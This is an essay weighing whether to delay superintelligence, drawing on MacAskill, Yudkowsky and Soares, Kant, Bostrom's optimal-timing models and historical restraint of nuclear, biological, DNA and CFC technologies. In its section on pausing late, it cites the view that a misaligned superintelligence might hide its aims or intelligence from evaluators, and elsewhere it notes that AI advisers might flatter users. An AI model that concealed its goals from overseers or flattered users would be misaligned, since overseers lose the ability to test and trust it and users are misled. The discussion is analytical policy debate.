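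MacAskill accepts that well-informed people with a vast amount of time might still fail to agree. He says this would make him more suspicious of the idea that morality has a single correct answer. They could then compromise, for instance by devoting one part of civilisation to art and ordinary human flourishing and another to pure bliss. Reflection that ended this way would still be useful, because it would show that nobody was entitled to impose one answer on everybody. But people could agree to compromise now, without first spending thousands of years confirming that they disagree.

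Philosophy makes some progress, though slowly. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, points to theories that philosophers once took seriously and have mostly given up. One is logical positivism, roughly the view that a statement is meaningless unless it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. Philosophers seem better at discovering which theories fail than at agreeing on one that works, but ruling out failed theories might still prevent some disasters.

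People also probably don't learn about values through calm reflection. Stocker notes that Thucydides hoped to write a history for all time, but could write it only because he had lived through a particular war. Slavery ended through revolts, wars and political campaigns as well as arguments, and the slaves in Haiti freed themselves in the 1790s without waiting for philosophers to agree. A society that paused to reflect would also have blind spots. If its wealth depended on digital minds, its philosophers might defend using them as readily as Aristotle defended slavery.

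More time can make a society's beliefs worse. A reader of Overcoming Bias warned that in a long debate the ideas that spread best could crowd out the true ones. Europeans had centuries to reconsider their belief in witches, yet it led to tens of thousands of executions. During a pause, a thousand researchers might study human judgement, or companies might stockpile chips. Those who want to wait therefore need to explain what people would do in the meantime, who would pay for it, and how anyone would notice that people had become wiser.

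### Making people cleverer first

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They suggest that, during the halt, biotechnology might produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment. They think today's researchers have little hope of solving it, and that the first serious failure would kill everyone.

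This is a proposal to wait until people are more skilled, rather than wiser. It avoids one weakness of the long reflection, because researchers can more easily check whether people have become better at solving hard problems than whether they have become better at ethics. However, the slow versions would take decades, since a child born next year from a genetically selected embryo will not be doing research until the late 2040s. Embryo selection also has only a small effect so far. In a 2019 simulation by Ehud Karavani and colleagues, picking the most promising of ten embryos raised expected IQ by about two and a half points. A treatment that made adults much more intelligent would be quicker, but none exists.

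Greater intelligence would also give some people an advantage over others before anyone knew how they would use it. Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that improving intelligence without improving morality could be dangerous, because it would speed up the discovery of new ways to do harm. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a few hundred brilliant people who understand the danger are less frightening than a superintelligence that nobody understands. That is a good answer if they are right about how close the danger is and how hard alignment is. If alignment is moderately difficult, changing human biology to solve it would mean making an irreversible choice to avoid another one.

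### The fool and the water

Long before Mill made his exception for "backward" societies, the English historian Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked the idea behind it in his essay on Milton (1825). He mocked politicians who said that no people should be free until they were fit to use their freedom, comparing them to the fool in an old story "who resolved not to go into the water till he had learnt to swim". He added that people who must become wise and good in slavery before they gain their liberty may wait for ever.

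Immanuel Kant had made a similar remark in a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). He disliked hearing clever men say that a people, or a landowner's serfs, were not yet ripe for freedom. He argued that on that assumption freedom would never come, because people become ready for it only by using it. He admitted that their first attempts would be crude, and more dangerous than living under someone else's orders and care.

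Macaulay later made an exception much like Mill's. In 1833 he told the House of Commons that India could not have representative institutions, and that British rule might educate Indians until they were ready to demand them.

Applied to AI, the remark about the fool is an objection to the third premise. If people learn to govern a technology only by living with it, a society that waits until it is ready will never be ready. There is a good deal of truth in this. Lawyers learned about chatbots' false citations after colleagues had filed some in court, and no committee in 2015 could have written sensible rules for systems that nobody had yet used.

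But a learner who drowns usually drowns alone, and other swimmers learn from it. Kant's newly freed serfs could also ruin a harvest and try again the next year. If one failure with AI killed everybody or set up a permanent tyranny, nobody could apply the lesson. Macaulay's argument assumes that learners survive most of their mistakes, and people who fear AI deny that this would hold for AI. Kant and Macaulay were also defending people's right to govern themselves, whereas a company that builds superintelligence is also risking the lives of people who never consented.

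Societies could practise on AI systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, as swimmers start in the shallow end, and build stronger ones only after learning to handle those. This fits much of what Macaulay and Kant wanted, and it is compatible with waiting at each stage. It depends on the lessons still applying to stronger systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think the important ones won't, because a system that can't overpower its makers may behave differently from one that can. Nobody can fully test this without building the stronger system. Still, governments can learn from weak systems how to inspect companies, and companies can learn how to report accidents. Those skills would be useful even if stronger systems behaved differently.

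### Whether AI could supply the wisdom

If weaker AI is safe enough to practise on, it might also help people think. Waiting would then delay the best tool for gaining the understanding that people were waiting for. Stocker considers an extreme version of this argument. On one estimate, all the human brains that have ever existed have performed about 10^36 calculations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10^42 in a second. Such a computer could repeat all of human thought in a millionth of a second, so the long reflection might be over within hours. Stocker replies that somebody would first have to build the computer safely, and that philosophy may not be a kind of calculation.

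There is modest evidence for a less extreme version. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent for a couple of months. This is encouraging because such beliefs are hard to change, but AI can presumably also persuade people to believe false things. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI can change people's minds than that it will make them wiser.

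Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. He thinks humans gained some philosophical knowledge as a by-product of general intelligence, even though evolution didn't select for it, and that AI might do the same. He also concedes that intelligence may only make beliefs consistent, in which case someone who reasons perfectly from a wrong idea would still reach a wrong conclusion.

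MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can leave some problems, but not all, to later AI. If AI will soon discover drugs far faster than people can, for example, searching for them by hand today has limited value. A sceptic might say that every problem except alignment can wait, since a misaligned superintelligence would make the others irrelevant and an aligned one would solve them. But a group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country before superintelligence existed, and would then control the superintelligence that was supposed to help.

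Other opportunities disappear before the help arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last important one stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of winning a race to superintelligence and controlling everything. It should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources, because the first fifth of such enormous wealth is worth far more to it than the last. Once a country has won, it no longer has a reason to share, so a society that postpones every hard question until it has better advisers will lose the chance to make such bargains.

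The advice also has to be good, and people have to take it. AI advisers might flatter users by confirming what they already believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians could already consult impartial experts, yet choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology. A vain leader with access to a wise AI may ask it for help with speeches rather than for advice.

Even a conscientious leader would face a circular problem, because she would need good judgement to recognise good advice. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that only somebody who knows medicine can tell a real doctor from a quack. In practice, patients get round this by noticing who recovers. Bentham's Bulldog describes a similar proposal for philosophy by the AI researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. They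 would find out which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then trust those AIs on ethics. But an excellent record in mathematics may be weak evidence of good moral judgement.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that philosophers could pick out AIs slightly better at philosophy than themselves, those AIs could pick out better ones, and so on, because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. If there were ten steps and each choice had a 90 per cent chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 35 per cent of the time. Later judges might correct an early mistake or build on it. In an interview with Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, Moorhouse was sceptical that this repeated judging would work well enough. They also discussed the danger that judges would reject moral conclusions because they sounded strange. For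 example, a panel of Athenian philosophers would probably have failed an AI that condemned slavery.

In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes AI that doubts its own conclusions, takes small steps and seeks agreement before acting, including from people and AIs that disagree with it. An AI can be this humble even if it is more capable than the people it consults, just as a professor who could out-argue any student about Kant can still allow that a student might be right. Bad advice would be less dangerous because nobody would have to accept it at once. However, an AI that waits for agreement would be limited by the wisdom of the people whose agreement it seeks.

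Dai draws a different conclusion from the usefulness of AI. When another writer argued that a pause would do perhaps ten times more good once AI could help, Dai asked why there should be only one pause. An early pause could create the institutions and the precedent for a later one, and he suggests ending it only when people know how to build aligned AIs that are competent in philosophy and strategy. This is the most reasonable form of the argument for waiting, because it sets a definite goal that people can work towards without finishing moral philosophy first. Somebody would still have to judge whether an AI was competent in philosophy, and the companies waiting to sell it would have a strong incentive to say it was.

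## What waiting costs and how long it pays to wait

Any wait, whatever its purpose, means that some people will die before the benefits arrive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tried to calculate how long a wait is worth that loss. He took a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. In practice, he counted only people alive today. He doesn't claim that this view is right overall, only that its implications are worth knowing.

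The paper surprised readers who knew Bostrom for his warnings about extinction, but the idea wasn't new to him. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, already notes that the person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation she will probably die within months. She could wait for a better surgeon, though her heart may fail first. He argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

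His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine gives everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, for as long as they live. Their life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent.

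The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much success would gain. If success extended a person's remaining life from 40 years to 60, launching would be worthwhile only at a risk below one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would rise to two thirds.

The arithmetic is correct, but it mainly shows that a large enough benefit can outweigh almost anything. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to conclude that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He meant only that life expectancy rises under those assumptions.

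### A worked example

In the more useful model, people can wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everybody, and that this risk falls by a tenth of its current value each year. Waiting one year lowers it from 50 to 45 per cent. Meanwhile, in Bostrom's model, 2.5 per cent of people die. They would have had a 50 per cent chance of dying in the launch anyway, so their deaths lower the average chance of survival by about 1.25 percentage points, while the safer launch raises it by 5. Waiting is clearly better. But each further year removes less risk than the one before, and a launch would have been more and more likely to save the people who die waiting.

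To find the best moment, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ the risk today and g the fraction by which the risk falls each year. Bostrom converts g into a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g). If the launch happens after t years, people can expect to live another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term counts the years before the launch and the second the years after it. E is greatest when the risk has fallen to

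p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

For g = 10 per cent, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 18.6 per cent. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall from 50 per cent to p*, which matches Bostrom's table. Waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. The table below applies the same formula to other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
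| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

(Putting g into the formula in place of r makes little difference when progress is slow, but at 50 per cent a year it gives 4.8 years instead of 3.9.)

If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 per cent a year. Both faster and slower progress shorten it. If researchers halve the risk every year, little of it remains after four years, so waiting longer gains little. If they reduce it by only 1 per cent a year, a year's wait removes half a percentage point of risk but loses more than a whole point to deaths, so there is no reason to wait. In the model, launching at once is best whenever the risk falls by less than about 2.3 per cent a year.

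Bostrom's death rate is too high for short waits, however. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population, less than a third of his 2.5 per cent. His figure is higher because he spreads the deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. If today's death rate continued, the wait in the example would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. The right wait is somewhere in between, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Bostrom's finding that most waits should last less than ten years is therefore partly a result of this simplification.

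### Impatience and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate, usually 3 per cent a year. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years of life today, and the 40 years people can already expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the shorter one. If the only choice were now or never, people should refuse any risk above about 44 per cent, compared with 97 per cent without discounting. Discounting also lengthens the wait in the worked example from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, discounting changes the advice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

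Impatience can also shorten the wait. If life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, impatient people want that better life sooner, and the wait in the example falls to 6.7 years. Even if life would be ten thousand times better, some risks would still be too high to justify launching, because people would want to improve their chances of reaching that life.

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. To reflect this, Bostrom uses health economics estimates that doubling the amount of life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. This lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, but the launch still goes ahead with about a one-in-five chance of killing everybody. The estimates were not made for thousand-year lives, so it is hard to know whether they hold at that scale.

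### Arriving early and pausing late

So far the model assumes that safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn most just after a superintelligence exists but before anyone has deployed it widely, because they can then study the real system and use its abilities to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months, then by 25 per cent over the next year, and more slowly after that. The risk therefore falls by nearly half in the first sixteen months.

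Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before launching it. Suppose the system will be ready in five years and the risk, now 50 per cent, falls by 10 per cent a year until then. The best plan is to pause for about 1.3 years once the system is ready. But if developers could have the system today, they would do better to take it and wait 4.1 years before launching, which is about two years earlier than under the first plan.

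The pause also gives researchers time to test the system. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers test it each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everybody passes a test 80 per cent of the time, so the tests reliably catch only very dangerous systems, but they still help. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk, because good results persuade people to stop waiting.

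Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later depends on this early burst of progress, and nobody has measured how large it would be. Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate a pattern and tells readers not to dwell on the numbers. Studying the finished system might also help less than he assumes. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who calls Bostrom a major influence on his thinking, points out that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims or its intelligence from the people examining it. He cites growing evidence that present systems are starting to show the awareness of their own situation that this would require.

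The advice also assumes that somebody can keep a finished superintelligence unused for a year or more. But Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. A developer that followed the first half of his advice and then could not pause would have made things worse.

### Who gains from haste

The best launch date depends on a person's age. With the same 50 per cent risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the formula implies that an 80-year-old man with eight years to live should want a launch at once, while a 20-year-old woman with sixty years to live should want to wait almost 13 years. He has only about a one-in-five chance of living that long. This calculation understates their disagreement, because a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects for everybody after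 a successful launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a few years.

Like the older man, the sick and the poor have less to lose if the launch fails, and many of them can't wait. Governments sometimes give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, and Bostrom argues that doing so here would favour an earlier launch. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and although poor countries have younger populations, their people still have fewer years left on average.

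This is a serious argument against treating delay as the cautious choice, since the people most comfortable with waiting are often young, healthy and well off. But it assumes that the cures would reach the poor. Effective combination treatment for HIV reached rich countries in 1996, yet by the end of 2003 only about 2% of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed it were receiving it. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gave an extreme example in which only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, even though everyone else had also risked their lives.

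Some people think a person of about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. If so, the old would gain little from a launch and the young could lose most of their lives, which would favour a much longer wait. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which hospital patients aged 80 and over valued their remaining time highly even though they were ill. More than two thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

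Old people may prefer to wait for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people have parents and grandparents too, so the effects roughly cancel. But they may not cancel within a family. A grandmother might gladly give up a small chance of a much longer life to protect her grandson from a large risk of death, and he might not ask her to take that risk for him.

### If the wait is for wisdom

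Bostrom applies his models only to technical safety, but they are easy to extend to waiting for humanity to become wiser, by letting g be the rate at which growing maturity reduces the chance that people will misuse or mismanage a superintelligence. What follows is an inference from his formula, not a result he published.

At his death rates and a starting risk of 50 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if it would halve the risk within about thirty years. At today's lower death rate, the limit would be roughly a century, at least for the first few years of the wait. Better inspection of AI companies might meet the thirty-year limit, but moral philosophy probably wouldn't, judging by its record. People alive today would gain nothing from a long reflection lasting centuries, because they would die before it ended.

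However, even a slow gain in wisdom can be worth waiting for if it prevents something worse than death. Bostrom's models count failure as death, but moral failure can have a different result from technical failure. An immature society might use an obedient superintelligence to set up a permanent tyranny. One reader of the paper objected that people could end up in servitude with no escape. If such a future would be as bad as a successful one would be good, the level of risk at which people should launch is halved. With progress of 10 per cent a year, the wait then grows from 9.4 to about 16 years, and with progress of only 1 per cent, from nothing to about 37 years.

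The best time to wait may also be different. Engineers may need the finished system to learn how to make it safe, but a parliament can set up an inspectorate or debate the rights of digital minds before the system exists. If such progress doesn't require superintelligence, the years before it arrives are more useful than Bostrom's models suggest, and there is less reason to hurry through them. But if AI greatly helps people think, part of his case for hurrying still holds.

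### Counting future generations

An impersonal view also counts the good of possible future people. Bostrom's best-known argument about delay, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), takes this view and puts reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. He observed that every second before humanity settles space wastes energy that could have supported an enormous number of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and extinction would lose all the lives they could ever support. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, for example, that reduction would be worth one per cent of the time, or ten million years. He also noted that people who care only about those now alive would have to put more weight on speed.

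This doesn't mean humanity should wait for ever, since something else might destroy it in the meantime. Toby Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 7 per cent a century from dangers other than AI. If a successful superintelligence would remove those dangers, then in a version of the worked example that counts only humanity's survival, the best time to launch is after about 40 years, when the risk from launching has fallen to about 0.7 per cent. That wait is much longer than 9.4 years but far shorter than ten million.

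Most people are somewhere between these views, caring most about themselves and their families but also to some extent about future generations. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to protect those who come later. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth a year, a purely selfish group would wait eight months and could expect to live 1,120 years. The more generous group would wait eleven years and could expect to live about 1,008 years, with a risk at launch of about 6 per cent instead of about 19. Bostrom's advice to hurry therefore depends heavily on his decision to leave future people out.

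Some economists think faster growth could make humanity safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that humanity may be in a dangerous period, when it is rich enough to build devastating technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they care less about buying another car and more about staying alive, so they spend more on safety. If the yearly risk of catastrophe were 0.1 per cent and the period lasted 200 years, the total risk would be about 18 per cent. If faster growth halved the period but raised the yearly risk to 0.15 per cent, the total would fall to about 14 per cent.

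This argument works for dangers that build up year by year, such as the danger of nuclear war. It works less well if most of the danger comes from a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence, because taking that step sooner doesn't make it safer and leaves less time to prepare. The argument also assumes that societies respond sensibly as they get richer, and people who think humanity is immature will doubt that.

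The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs growth against extinction more directly in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In one example, AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times what a person spends in a year, and that this multiple rises as people get richer. Society should switch the AI off when the multiple reaches ten, because a 1 per cent chance of losing everything then cancels out a 10 per cent gain. If the benefit of extra money shrinks at a moderate rate, that takes 40 years, by which time incomes are 55 times higher and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If the benefit shrinks faster, society should stop after only four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent.

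Whether people should accept a large risk for money depends mostly on how much they would enjoy being very rich. There isn't the same doubt about the value of a longer life, and Bostrom notes that in Jones's model, far more risk is acceptable if AI also lowers death rates. The case for haste therefore rests on the medical advances AI could bring.

An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that humanity could easily be rational to accept risks of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. Making AI safer might then fail to reduce the danger when developers compete, because a selfish developer who would have held back at a risk of 30 per cent may go ahead once better methods bring it down to 15.

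### Preferences, consent and other cures

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the online discussion that Bostrom counts years of good life and ignores most of what people want. Many want their children to flourish, the world to continue, and their society to be one they can understand. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website that hosted the discussion, compared Bostrom's standpoint to that of someone willing to kill others to avoid his own death. He added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers often work out what a single part implies.

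That is a fair defence of the method, but some of the paper's language is stronger than the method supports. Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future people don't count. A failed operation kills one patient, but human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

Another reader changed the deal to show what the life-expectancy calculation leaves out. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. In Bostrom's model, this is equivalent to a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody, because average life expectancy is the same. Most people would find the certain killing horrible, yet it would at least leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that his simplest model ignores fairness, and that deliberately killing people might be morally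 different from letting technology develop. His reply is reasonable, but the example still shows that a gain in average life expectancy can't by itself justify a gamble with everybody's life.

The patient in Bostrom's analogy has also agreed to the operation, and Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he would want at least a solid majority to agree. Bostrom told his critics that he was analysing the choice, not deciding who should make it. But if people have a right to refuse, a calculation that favours the operation can only inform their decision, and many who understood it would still refuse.

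Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument about cures in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They too want a superintelligence eventually and think it could do wonderful things. But they deny that rushing would save lives, because a superintelligence built in a hurry "kills exactly the same people" it was supposed to save. They want doctors to pursue gene therapy and cancer vaccines instead, with help from specialised AI, and to preserve the brains of the dying until medicine can revive them. They also point out that nobody seems to have asked the sick whether they would endanger their families for a possible cure.

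A hurried launch saves hardly anybody if it is almost certain to fail. But for someone who puts the risk of failure at 10 per cent, a long delay is a real loss because it postpones cures. Brain preservation is a doubtful substitute for those cures, since nobody has revived a preserved person. Bostrom thinks there is a somewhat decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but very few people sign up for them.

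Ordinary medical progress is a stronger alternative, and Bostrom agrees that it would change his answer. If people became confident that the rate of decline from ageing would drop by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence with about the same risk of dying as they now face over ten years. One reader complained that Bostrom models this possibility without estimating how likely it is, although he gives detailed schedules for progress in AI safety. The complaint is justified, because a treatment for ageing that didn't need a superintelligence would remove much of the reason to hurry.

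## Whether societies can hold a technology back

Bostrom's calculations leave open who decides when to launch a superintelligence and how that person makes everybody else wait. In practice, several companies and at least two governments would have to hold back at the same time, each knowing that the others might not. In the twentieth century, governments and scientists tried to restrain at least four dangerous technologies, with results that ranged from near failure to almost complete success. This record is more mixed than many people suggest when they say that such restraint is hopeless because nobody has ever stopped a useful technology.

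### Four attempts at restraint

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to put all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onward, under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. Either order would have left one side vulnerable. The plan had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

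Governments had more success later. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that already had it kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the other members agreed to do without and accepted inspections in return for help with nuclear power. Nearly sixty years later there are nine nuclear states. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries relied on American protection and some never wanted a bomb. Inspectors also missed a secret programme in Iraq until after the Gulf War of 1991. The treaty slowed the spread of the weapons much more than it restrained the states that had them, whose stockpiles grew to about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s.

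In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to do the same. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned these weapons entirely but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

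This is the best historical evidence for the fear that if one side stops, the other will carry on. But a country that has another defence risks little by stopping alone. Nixon's decision did little harm to American security because the United States still had nuclear weapons and its generals had never found much use for biological ones.

Biologists paused some of their own research in 1974. The American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. No law required scientists to comply, but as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume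 most of the work under rules matched to the danger. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

The halt on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, and the diseases people feared never appeared. The field was small, a researcher who ignored the halt risked losing grants and friends, and there was little money in the work yet. Genentech was founded in April 1976, after the halt had ended. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT again until a panel of residents, most of them not scientists, had studied the matter. The panel recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards, which is some evidence that ordinary people can judge such questions.

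The greatest success was the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production, and they later agreed to end it. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country gained little by staying out, and a fund helped poorer countries with the cost. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has eliminated about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty covers. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising unexpectedly. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

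| Technology | Who had to hold back | How outsiders could check | Commercial value | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A few states at first, dozens later | Inspections of large, unusual plants | None for bombs, high for power stations | No ban, slow spread, nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | Any state with modern laboratories | Hardly at all | None for weapons, high for medicine | Ban in 1972, huge secret Soviet programme |
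| Recombinant DNA | A small field of scientists | Colleagues and funders would notice | Little in 1974, enormous later | Voluntary halt of about seven months, then rules |
| CFCs | A few dozen producers and every government | Air samples | High, but with substitutes | Almost complete phase-out |

AI has something in common with each of these technologies. Like the bomb, it divides rival powers and, at the frontier, depends on scarce equipment that is hard to hide. Like biology, it looks much the same in civilian and military use, which is why Vaynman and Volpe expect it to be hard to limit through arms control. As with recombinant DNA in 1974, its leading developers are a small community who know one another and warned of the dangers themselves. Like CFCs, it comes mainly from a few large companies.

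AI differs from all four in its commercial value. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of sales at DuPont, their largest manufacturer, which also expected to sell the replacements. An AI company has no business besides AI. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion and was the largest in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The nearest thing to a substitute for superintelligence is the specialised AI that Aguirre favours, and investors would have to believe that it could earn as much.

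### If we wait, someone worse goes first

The most common argument against waiting is that a careful developer who stops will only hand the lead to a careless one. Written out, it runs:

1. If the careful developers stop, others will carry on.
2. The others will reach dangerous AI before the wait has done much good.
3. The world will be worse off if they get there first.
4. By racing, the careful developers remove more danger than they add.
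5. No agreement could make everybody wait.

Therefore the careful developers should race.

Some developers would probably carry on if others slowed down. While OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in the autumn of 2026, Google released four new frontier models in about a month, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes. However, the slowdowns were so short that rivals hardly had time to decide whether to follow.

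How quickly others would catch up depends on who waits. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A single company that waits a year will therefore lose its lead. If all the American companies waited together, they would have perhaps six months before a Chinese company overtook them. They might have longer, because a company that has been following a leader may slow down when the leader does. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows if it is judged by whether China would push the frontier much further by itself.

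Someone who mainly fears tyranny has good reason to care whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the most powerful AI first. But if nobody can control a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the builder's politics make no difference. So the more pessimistic someone is about alignment, the weaker they should find the race argument. Yet some people who make that argument are very worried about alignment.

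Racing also makes everybody hurry, so even the safest developer in the world can make the world more dangerous by competing. Suppose a careful company has a 60 per cent chance of winning the race, and would then have a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while its equally hurried rival would have a 35 per cent chance if it won. The total risk is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 35, or 29 per cent. If the careful company drops out, the rival is sure to win but can take its time. Dropping out is therefore safer only if the extra time cuts the rival's risk from 35 per cent to below 29 per cent.

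In the autumn of 2026, a public argument broke out over what people inside the companies should do about this. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in which employees who think their company is recklessly endangering the world leave and warn the public. Vitalik Buterin explains in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander wants to keep open a different plan, in which the companies that care most about alignment would build as long a lead as they can, stop just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use the lead to make it safe.

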